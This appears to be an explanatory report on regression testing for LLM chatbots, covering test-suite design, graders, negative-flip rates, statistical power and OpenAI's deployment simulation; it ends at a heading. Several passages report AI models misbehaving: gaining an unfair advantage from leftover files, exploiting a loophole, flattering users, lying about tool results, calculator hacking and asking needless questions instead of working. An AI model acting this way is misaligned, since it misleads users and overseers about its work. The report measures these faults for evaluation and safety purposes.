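Some cases should cover the tasks people use the chatbot for most. Staff usually check a few of these by hand before each release, so Anthropic suggests starting with those checks. Other cases come from the developer's written rules of behaviour. If the rules forbid encouraging anyone to stop prescribed treatment without medical advice, the suite should include the pill message and the same cheerful announcement about insulin.

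The rest of the test cases come from past failures, which are recorded in the bug tracker and in complaints to customer support. Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its suite from users' actual projects. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, report that the suite measures quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours each time the model changes.

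*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes how to turn rules into test cases. To test for leaks, testers plant a fictitious patient's name in the documents that the chatbot can search, then try to make the chatbot reveal it. To test for bias, they send pairs of questions that differ only in one detail, such as the patient's age, and compare the replies.

Each rule needs test cases where it applies and cases where it doesn't. When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A model that searches for almost everything would do well on a suite with only the first kind. For the pill rule, the developer could add a case in which a user cheerfully gives up vitamin gummies and a stern lecture would be the wrong response.

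Each case also has to be fair. Anthropic says two experts should independently reach the same verdict, and it recommends writing a reference answer to prove that the case can be passed. Its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where one grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed several such problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. A broken case is hard to notice in a regression suite because it fails under both the old version and the new one, so it never shows a difference between them.

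To freeze a case, the developer saves all its inputs, including the conversation history, the retrieved documents and the settings. Otherwise a changed reply to the pill message might come from a new leaflet in the search index. The saved inputs should still pass through the harness that the public uses, since Grok's July 2025 failure came from code that assembled its input. Each run also needs a clean start, because in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts.

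### What each kind of grader misses

| Grader | How it might grade the pill message | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply must equal a stored text | Good replies in other words, which it fails |
| Rule or property check | The reply must contain "doctor" or "pharmacist" | Meaning: "No need to bother your doctor!" passes |
| Model as judge | A second model reads the reply and decides whether it warns the user | Errors the judge can't recognise; its verdicts may also vary between runs |
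| Human | A pharmacist reads the reply | Rare faults, because people can read only a small sample; reviewers also tire and disagree |

Anthropic advises grading replies with code wherever possible, using a model where grading needs judgement, and having people mainly check the model's grades. Code is good at checking format. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks because a small change to a prompt can alter a reply's structure so that other software can no longer read it.

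For free text, *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) suggests replacing exact comparison with scoring by a model, measuring similarity in meaning, or comparing several candidate replies. But a crude similarity measure may rate "Don't stop your pills" and "do stop your pills" as nearly the same, because they are close in wording and subject.

Graders can also be too strict about method. In a flight-booking test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and the test counted this as a failure. Anthropic therefore prefers to grade what the model produced, not the steps it took.

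*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model judge can report a regression where unit tests find an improvement. The original and a retrained version of the programming model CodeLlama each attempted 164 small tasks ten times, which gave 3,280 programs. In unit tests, which run the code, the retrained version's failure rate was 1.95 percentage points lower than the original's. GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the code was correct by reading it and the tests, reported a regression of 3.01 points.

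The judge caught only 40% of the faulty programs and missed some plain syntax errors. It also rejected correct code, in one case on the false ground that neither "grunt" nor "prune" contains the letters "run". GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, and a current judge would probably do better, but the developer has to check that against human verdicts. Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" and using a separate judge for each quality, such as accuracy or tone.

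### How a new judge creates a false regression

The judge is a model too, and it may change between two runs of the suite. Let f be the true share of bad replies, s the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and a the share of good replies that it wrongly fails. The failure rate the developer sees is then:

r = sf + a(1 − f)

In an invented example, 10% of the chatbot's replies are bad both before and after an edit, so the edit did no harm. The old judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly fails 2% of good ones, so the reported failure rate is 9.0% + 1.8% = 10.8%. The judge's provider then updates it, and the new version still catches 90% of bad replies but wrongly fails 8% of good ones. The reported rate rises to 9.0% + 7.2% = 16.2%. The developer sees an apparent regression of 5.4 percentage points and may spend days looking for its cause in the prompt. A more lenient judge could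 similarly hide a real regression.

The developer can solve this by storing the old version's replies as well as its scores. When the judge changes, the developer regrades the stored replies with the new judge and uses those scores as the baseline. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions, the reported difference is (s − a) times the true difference, so an imperfect judge understates the change but gets its direction right. The CodeLlama comparison suggests that these rates can differ between versions, because one judge graded both and still got the direction of the change wrong.

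### Six failures inside a better score

With the graders in place, the developer records the old version's results and runs the new version. One run per case is seldom enough. In an example from Anthropic, a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. The developer should therefore compare pass rates over several runs or require a minimum, such as four passes in five runs.

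Suppose the suite has 100 cases and the new version raises the number of passes from 80 to 82. The total looks like a small improvement, but the case-by-case results look like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed (80) | 74 | 6 |
| Old version failed (20) | 8 | 12 |

The new version fixed eight cases and broke six. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which comes from research on image recognition, defines the negative-flip rate as the share of all N cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

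NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(oldᵢ right and newᵢ wrong)

The term 1(…) equals 1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise, so the rate here is 6/100, or 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 6/80, or 7.5%. A developer with a 7% limit would release the update under the first definition and block it under the second.

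*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) brought the measure to language models and found negative flips even after the slightest changes in training. In *MUSCLE* (2024), the rate of negative flips exceeded 60% in the worst cases and tended to be higher when the overall gain was small. Some of the high figures came from summarisation, where a grader gives a continuous score and even a slight drop can count as a flip. The tendency towards more flips with smaller gains still matters for a chatbot, because a routine edit usually changes the overall score very little.

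The six failures might be scattered across six subjects or all be about medication, which only a comparison by category can show.

### Three changes to ordinary regression testing

Ma and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should evaluate slices of related cases, track prompt and model versions together, and allow for randomness. They drew each proposal from their study of toxicity labels, which is now dated.

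One study used 1,000 comments from a general website and 174 discussions from GitHub. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons between an older and a newer model, and most of those falls exceeded five points. The move from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the general comments by 11.8 points on average and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8 points. A developer who tested only general comments would have missed that drop. Within the toxic GitHub discussions, attacks on someone's code made up 21.6% of the cases but 33.3% of the regressions.

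The reason to track prompt and model versions together is that 55% of the model updates helped some prompts and hurt others. On the general comments, a detailed instruction was the best of the four prompts until the last update, after which it trailed a prompt with examples by 8.7 points. A record that "Prompt 12 passed" is therefore of little use unless it also names the model. It should name the grader too, for the reasons above.

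To study randomness, Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer every time, so rerunning the test would not remove them. Repeated runs help a developer separate these regressions from those where the model's answer varies between runs.

Of the 1,000 general comments, 959 were non-toxic, so a program that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9% accuracy, more than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. Accuracy on that dataset mostly depended on how often a model labelled harmless comments toxic. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, a score that gives the rare toxic comments more weight, but this imbalance is still a good reason to report results by slice.

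Their slices relied on labels that other researchers had attached to the GitHub discussions. Most developers have no such labels, and later work has tried to do without them. Dixit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RETAIN*, built a tool in which one model describes how two sets of replies differ and another marks the replies that show a given difference. In a synthetic test, 69% of the replies marked as having an error did have it, but the tool marked only 38% of the replies with that error.

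Twelve people experienced in writing prompts also tried the tool. In 15-minute sessions, they found 165 errors with it and 86 with a spreadsheet. But they found only slightly more kinds of error with the tool, an average of 2.56 compared with 2.22. The number of kinds matters more than the total number of errors to a developer who wants to know what has gone wrong.

*CASPER* groups programming tasks into slices on which the old version worked in similar ways and had similar success. It then runs a few tasks from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. Checking slices in this order found regressions sooner than checking them in random order. When the model changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the share of software issues it resolved rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but results got worse on 7 of 52 slices. Some of the seven may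 be due to chance, because each slice held only 5 to 16 tasks and one extra failure was enough to count as worse.

### What a comparison by category found

*ReCatcher* is a regression suite for language models that write Python code. It has the model in use and a proposed replacement each attempt every task ten times. Unit tests check whether the programs work, other tools look for faults such as syntax errors and duplicated code, and timed runs measure speed and memory. Abbassi and colleagues compare speed only on tasks that both models solve, because a faster program isn't an improvement if it gives wrong results.

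Switching from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o raised the share of programs with missing imports or declarations by 51.64 percentage points on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical tasks. A program that uses a library without importing it crashes even if its logic is sound, and the share of correct programs fell by 12.19 points. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short puzzles, the share of correct programs rose by 4.15 points. The supposedly better model was therefore worse at the more realistic tasks, at least with the plain prompts in this experiment. A developer might have recovered much of the loss by adding one line to the prompt asking for complete imports, but only after seeing which category had failed.

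Retraining CodeLlama on exercises in the programming language Kotlin also gave mixed results. The retrained model solved slightly more tasks on HumanEval+, but the share of its Python programs with syntax errors rose by 12.93 percentage points.

*ReCatcher* also found that GPT-4o-mini wrote measurably slower solutions than GPT-4o for 80.49% of the HumanEval+ tasks. The paper's summary calls this an "80% performance degradation" in execution time, but the figure is the share of tasks with slower solutions and doesn't measure how much slower they were. On BigCodeBench, more tasks got faster solutions from GPT-4o-mini than slower ones.

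### Who decides that a result is good enough

A developer should write down which regressions will block a release before seeing the test results, because after a month of work on an improvement, almost any regression can look acceptable. The rule can differ by category. A leaked patient name might block a release on its own, while a slightly stiffer tone might only need a comment. Anthropic expects a system to pass nearly 100% of its regression suite, since the suite covers things the system could already do. Tests of new abilities start with low scores and can move into the regression suite once the system passes them reliably.

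Some rules set a margin. Dixit and colleagues' tool lets users choose a tolerance and treats any smaller difference between two scores as no difference. Other rules could limit negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier research that trains a new model while requiring its negative-flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. A developer can apply the same requirement at release, though a limit of zero would block nearly every new model if the suite is large and replies vary randomly.

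*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends that organisations decide in advance which results block a release, which call for further review and which start an incident response. It also scales the testing to the change. A minor prompt edit might require only the relevant part of the suite, while a new model provider might require the full suite and a new round of red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave.

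That last rule looks risky given the cases in the previous section. Claude Code's word limits and Grok's February instruction were each about a line long, and a developer who expects an edit to be minor will choose tests suited to a minor edit. Running a broad suite on every prompt edit, as Anthropic now promises to do for Claude Code, seems safer where cost allows. The framework also has no numerical thresholds, and nobody had tested it across several organisations when it was published.

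The people who set the pass mark often want the change to pass. The framework therefore recommends separating the roles of the development team, independent testers and domain experts. This helps when a team might explain away a bad result, but less when the company as a whole accepts the worse result, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reasoning effort and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna.

### Removing one line at a time

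When a new prompt fails the suite, the developer can use ablation to find the line responsible, as xAI and Anthropic did. The developer removes one line, runs the suite, and restores the line before removing the next. A prompt of 20 lines therefore takes 21 runs, including one with the full prompt. All runs use the same model, settings and graders.

The method can mislead when lines affect each other. Take the tone line and the instruction to keep replies under 40 words, with invented failure rates:

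| Lines in the prompt | Replies to risky medical plans without a clear warning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Tone line only | 2% |
| Length line only | 3% |
| Both | 20% |

A developer who tests each line alone sees increases of one and two points and expects a rate of about 4% with both. The actual rate is 20% because the interaction between the lines adds another 16 points. Removing one line at a time from the full prompt does reveal the problem, but the results are confusing because removing the tone line lowers the rate by 17 points and removing the length line lowers it by 18, although the two together added only 19.

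Removing lines one at a time can also miss an interaction between them. Suppose one line tells the chatbot to recommend a doctor before any change of medication, and another tells it never to endorse stopping treatment. Either line alone is enough to produce the warning, so removing just one changes nothing. A developer who wants a shorter prompt may then conclude that both are useless and delete them together.

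*GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (Ueno, Kogo and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable effect at IBM Japan. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced errors in an ordinary model. So did prompt tuning, which adds numbers learned from training data to the model's input. But adding examples to a model that already had prompt tuning tended to increase errors. The order of the steps also mattered, and the paper recommends settling the basic prompt before tuning.

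Testing every combination of lines in a long prompt is impractical, so the developer can first remove whole blocks, such as everything about style, and then test combinations within any block whose removal changes the results. Related lines are often close together, so this has a fair chance of finding the pair of medication rules.

Small edits are easier to test part by part. *CASPER* includes a real prompt change for a programming assistant that altered when to submit work, renamed the command for submitting, and banned further work afterwards. After the change, the share of issues resolved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and results got worse on 28 of 52 slices. The change's three parts make only eight combinations, so all of them can be tested if the harness accepts both names for the command.

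### Known faults and familiar tests

A regression suite catches only faults that somebody has already imagined or encountered. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and an update that made the model flatter users passed. Developers also see the same cases repeatedly and adjust the product until those cases pass. An instruction such as "always tell people to ring their doctor before stopping blood pressure pills" fixes the case about those pills but may do nothing for a user who wants to stop insulin.

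Defenders reply that developers add a case to the suite after each incident and each successful red-team attack, so some cases are added before any user gets hurt. This makes the same failure less likely to return, but it depends on how broadly the developer writes the new case. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* gives the example of 100 differently worded requests for the same function, of which the model should handle at least 95% correctly. It would be much harder to satisfy a hundred versions of the pill message, with other drugs and moods, by adding one narrow instruction.

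The developer can also hide some cases from the people who write the prompts. If the pass rate rises from 90% to 97% on the visible cases over a few months but only from 90% to 91% on the hidden ones, most of the visible gain probably comes from fitting the prompts to those cases. Hidden cases become less useful as the team uses them, so someone has to keep writing replacements. A case is no longer hidden once the team has studied and fixed its failure, and even if the team sees only a score, it learns a little that affects the next edit.

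Holding test cases back is a reasonable answer to the complaint about tuning. It helps much less with finding unknown faults, because the same people usually write both the hidden and the visible cases, with the same worries in mind. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* proposes grouping test prompts by meaning so that developers can cover different subjects. The groups could show, for example, that nobody has written a case about grief or tax.

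But a suite can cover every subject and still lack the right grader. An answer about tax that mentions a goblin will pass if the grader checks only the tax content, so someone should also read replies that passed. Anthropic's staff regularly read the full records of test runs, mainly to see whether the graders are fair, and a person reading them may also notice a habit that the graders don't check for.

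## How small or rare a fault can testing detect?

Even with the right test cases and the right grader, a developer will notice a fault only if it is large or common enough to stand out from random variation. The same chatbot, run twice on the same suite, might pass 60% of the cases the first time and 58% the second, so a two-point fall after a prompt edit is weak evidence that the edit did harm.

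The developer therefore sets a threshold and counts only larger falls as regressions. Chance can still push a harmless edit's score past the threshold, which is a false alarm, or hide a real fault. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless edits. Its power is the chance that it catches a real fault of a stated size, so a test with 80% power misses one such fault in five. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, and only more cases or less noise will reduce both. The 5% level and 80% power are conventions, and raising the power to 90% takes about a third more cases.

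A developer can check a test's false-alarm rate by comparing a version with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) did this with 40 model configurations on one set of questions. Two appeared to differ from themselves at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

### A fall from 60% to 57%

Suppose an edit lowers the chatbot's true pass rate from 60% to 57%. If each version answers its own random sample of cases, the number of cases per version is:

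n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates, 0.60 and 0.57, and d is the difference between them, 0.03. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures the noise. The result is 7.85 × 0.485 / 0.0009, or about 4,200 cases. Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

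Much of the noise arises because one version may happen to get easier cases. The developer can remove that part by giving both versions the same cases. Suppose the versions then disagree on 10% of them, with 6.5% going from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. That is still a three-point fall, but the other 90% of cases cancel out. The noise is now roughly the share of cases on which the versions disagree, D:

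n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / d² = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0009 ≈ 870

In 870 cases, the developer should see about 87 disagreements, 57 of them for the worse and 30 for the better. If the edit were harmless, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and 57 or more of the 87 would be for the worse in fewer than one in 300 such tests.

Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to check models compressed to run more cheaply. One compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.29 points lower than the original on about 20,000 cases, and the test flagged the fall. The two versions disagreed on 4.2% of cases, and at that rate the test would catch a true fall of 0.3 points only about two times in three.

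How much pairing reduces the number of cases needed depends on D. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model at temperature zero, sometimes on different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of results changed. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% changed on one set of hard questions. D may therefore exceed the example's 10% for a chatbot that runs at an ordinary temperature, and at 20% the developer needs about 1,740 cases. The 100-case suite in the previous section, where the versions disagreed on 14 cases, can reliably detect only falls of about ten points or more.

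Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping cases whose results never change between noisy runs. On one benchmark, this removed nearly half the cases and kept more than 85% of the disagreements. This approach suits tests of compressed copies of one model, but it is risky for a prompt edit or a new model. In the toxicity study by Ma and colleagues, most regressions occurred in cases where the model's answer did not vary between runs.

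### Running the same case again

Repeated runs reduce only part of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the parts. In simplified notation, if each version answers each case K times:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (C + R/K) / d²

R is the run-to-run variation of the two versions, which shrinks as K grows. C is the variation between cases, which arises because an edit may help with one message and hurt with another. More reruns do not reduce C.

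Miller's example has 198 questions, with C = 1/9 and R = 1/3. One run of each question can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points. Ten runs lower this to 7.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6. Ten runs produce 1,980 replies per version. If those replies came from 1,980 different questions instead, the detectable difference would be 4.2 points. New questions are therefore better than reruns when the developer is able to write them.

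Rerunning the same questions still helps considerably when the versions are similar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing results by question or averaging over runs lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang tested only tasks with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ in tests of tone or safety.

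Rerunning a test can also expose a case that fails only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures in about 5.5% of runs at temperature zero. A prompt with that failure rate passes a single run 94.5% of the time, and the developer would need 53 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

Rewording a case has some of the same limits as rerunning it. The developer learns less from a hundred versions of the message about blood pressure pills than from a hundred unrelated messages, because the versions tend to pass or fail together. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the correlation between answers about the same passage.

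### One failure in 200,000 messages

Some faults are severe but rare, such as telling a user to double a dose. Here the developer first wants to see the fault at all. If it occurs in a fraction p of messages, the chance of seeing none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages, this gives about 600,000 messages. The last column of the table assumes a service that handles 300 million messages a day.

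| How often the fault occurs | Messages for a 95% chance of seeing it | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,500 |

Such a service handles 600,000 messages in about three minutes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts test sets at only hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models. The formula also works in reverse. If a developer sees no failures in 1,000 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 900,000 failures a day on this service.

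These figures assume that the test messages resemble real ones and that the grader recognises the failure, which is harder on live traffic. Seeing a fault once also gives little information about its rate. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. A developer would need about 4.7 million messages per version to detect that an update had doubled a fault's rate from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000.

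Testing takes fewer runs if the developer can work out where the failures are. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method starts with random problems, then samples more from the values that produced failures, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling.

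That works for maths problems because every input is made from a template with known slots. Messages to a chatbot have no such template, though a developer could write one for a narrow subject, such as stopping a drug, with slots for the drug, the user's mood and the reason for stopping. The method also can't learn anything until it has found some failures by chance, and Kim and colleagues left out the problems on which failures were too rare.

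Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of rare failures without having to observe one. They estimate each test query's chance of producing a bad reply, even when that chance is tiny, and extend the trend among the ten highest chances to larger numbers of queries. With 900 queries, their forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse tests. Forecasts this accurate can help decide whether a risk needs more work, but they are too coarse to show that an update doubled it. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source.

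### A hundred checks at once

A suite may contain a separate check for each subject, and every check can raise a false alarm. With 100 independent checks at the 5% level, the developer should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms for every harmless change. The chance of none is 0.6%. With eight checks, the chance of at least one is still 34%, according to *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which discusses product experiments. A team that has to investigate five false alarms after every change will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

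The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each of the 100 checks then uses a 0.05% significance level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.48. For a check with 870 paired cases, the correction cuts the chance of catching the three-point fall from 80% to about 25%. Raising that chance back to 80% takes about 2,080 paired cases per check.

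The correction makes faults hardest to detect in small categories. One slice has fifty messages in which cheerful people announce risky medical decisions. Suppose five results change, all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to be better or worse, the probability of this would be 1/32, or about 3%, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The correction lowers that level to 0.05%, so the slice needs 11 such changes, because the probability for ten is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An edit that broke ten of the fifty warnings and fixed none would therefore raise no alarm.

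The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, here to 5%. The developer ranks the checks by p-value, the probability that a harmless edit would give a result at least as bad, and compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05%. If 20 checks have p-values of 1% or less, the procedure flags all 20, while Bonferroni flags only those at or below 0.05%. This helps when an edit damages many categories, but when it damages only one, the limit is usually the same as Bonferroni's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a power of 26% for Benjamini–Hochberg and 21% for Bonferroni in simulations of pass/fail data.

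A developer can also run fewer tests. Kübler and colleagues pool all cases into a single test, which works best for damage spread across categories. For damage in one category, they take the worst category's result and compare it with a simulation of how bad the worst category would look by chance.

The team can also repeat only the flagged checks on fresh cases. This reduces five false alarms to an average of 0.25, and a real fault that each round catches 80% of the time is caught in both rounds 64% of the time. That is much better than 25%, but the team has to keep a reserve of unused cases. Some faults, such as leaking a patient's name, need no statistical correction, because one confirmed case is a fault whatever the other 99 checks show.

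### What a suite can rule out

A suite of about a thousand cases, each run on both versions, can catch a fall of roughly three points in the overall pass rate if the versions disagree on about 10% of cases. It also has a good chance of revealing any fault that occurs at least once in every few hundred messages like those in the suite. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends such suites because a clean result is strong evidence against a common fault. Detecting a similarly small fall within one category takes about as many cases in that category as detecting the overall fall takes in the whole suite.

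For rare and severe faults, the developer needs adversarial tests, such as red teaming, that target the particular fault. Kaur uses illustrative figures to show why these can need far fewer trials than ordinary prompts. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts to give equally strong evidence that a fault occurs once in 2,000 messages rather than once in 1,000. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models gives no evidence when it fails. A successful attack shows that the fault is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

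A report of "no regressions found" should state the smallest regression the tests could have detected, as OpenAI does for its deployment simulations. Anthropic tested Claude Code's word limits for weeks and found no regressions, but it did not give this figure. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and readers can't tell whether the earlier tests could have detected it. Anthropic also does not say whether the drop was 3% of the score or three percentage points.

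Kaplan calculates the smallest reliably detectable shift as 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as in the formulas above). He trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. He found no reliable difference in self-interested answers or in compliance with harmful requests. But the test of self-interest, with 30 questions in six wordings each, could reliably detect a shift as small as 3.2 points, while the compliance test, with 35 requests, could detect only shifts of at least 14.7 points.

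The result on self-interest also held only when the model reasoned before answering. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model gave acceptable answers to those questions 30 percentage points less often than the copy did. Asking more questions with reasoning on would not have revealed that gap, so the report should give the settings as well as the size of fault the test could detect.

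## Can a release be simulated before it happens?

A regression suite contains only the messages that somebody thought to write. To get round this limit, OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, counts the faults in the new replies, and uses the fault rates as forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on several OpenAI releases. The method usually predicted the direction of large changes in fault rates correctly, but across all the faults it did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

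### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2. The simulation has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one it keeps the prefix, which ends with that message, and removes everything that came later.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
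4. OpenAI adds any important new fault to its list, fixes the grader for each fault, and measures how often each one occurs.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

One prefix might contain six messages about diet and then the message about quitting blood pressure pills. GPT-5.4 generates a new reply to that last message, but the earlier replies are still GPT-5.2's.

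Let r(X→Y) be the share of replies with a given fault when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations, and let r(X) be the share in X's own real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is then r(5.4→5.2), and the rate it tries to predict is r(5.4). Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

If the forecast is 10 faulty replies in 100,000 and the actual rate is 15, or the reverse, the error is 1.5. A ratio suits rare faults because a miss of 5 in 100,000 hardly matters for a fault that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies, but matters a lot for one that occurs once.

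The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of its 20 fault categories concern forbidden or unsafe content, such as harassment or dangerous advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader for every category.

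All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. The forecast therefore doesn't cover, for example, a conversation in which someone uploads a hospital letter and asks about the pills it lists.

### Large changes and small ones

OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, uses real messages that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these large changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven.

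Extremism accounts for some of that gap. None of the models produced an extremist reply in the older tests, so those tests predicted no change for any of the three releases, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong answer. In the ten cases where the older tests predicted a direction, they were right seven times and the simulation nine. A test that can't detect a change has a weakness, but extremist replies were so rare (at most 4.6 in 100,000) that a few conversations could have determined whether the rate rose or fell.

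Among the large changes, the simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests were right 16 times.

OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5 across all 20 categories and all three model changes. A much simpler forecast does about as well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

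Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, and they had preregistered the prediction, which means that they put it on public record before seeing the outcome. They scored each forecast with this loss:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of faulty replies among N real ones. The loss is lower when the forecast gives the observed number a higher probability. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, above the 0.05 threshold, so the result did not support the hypothesis.

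The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
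| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation very accurately forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. Its forecast for invented facts was so poor that it cancelled out this gain. Without that category, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than assuming no change, but preregistration exists largely to stop researchers from dropping a category because it worsens the result.

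Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat, and the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when little changes. Consistent with this, the simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't know before a release which categories will change a lot, so it can't trust the simulation only for those.

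Simulating the old model as well can remove some of the bias. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 36.5, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 63.4, so the correction reduces the error from a factor of 1.74 to 1.17. For sexual content, however, the same correction increases the error from 1.20 to 1.35.

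### What OpenAI preregistered, and when

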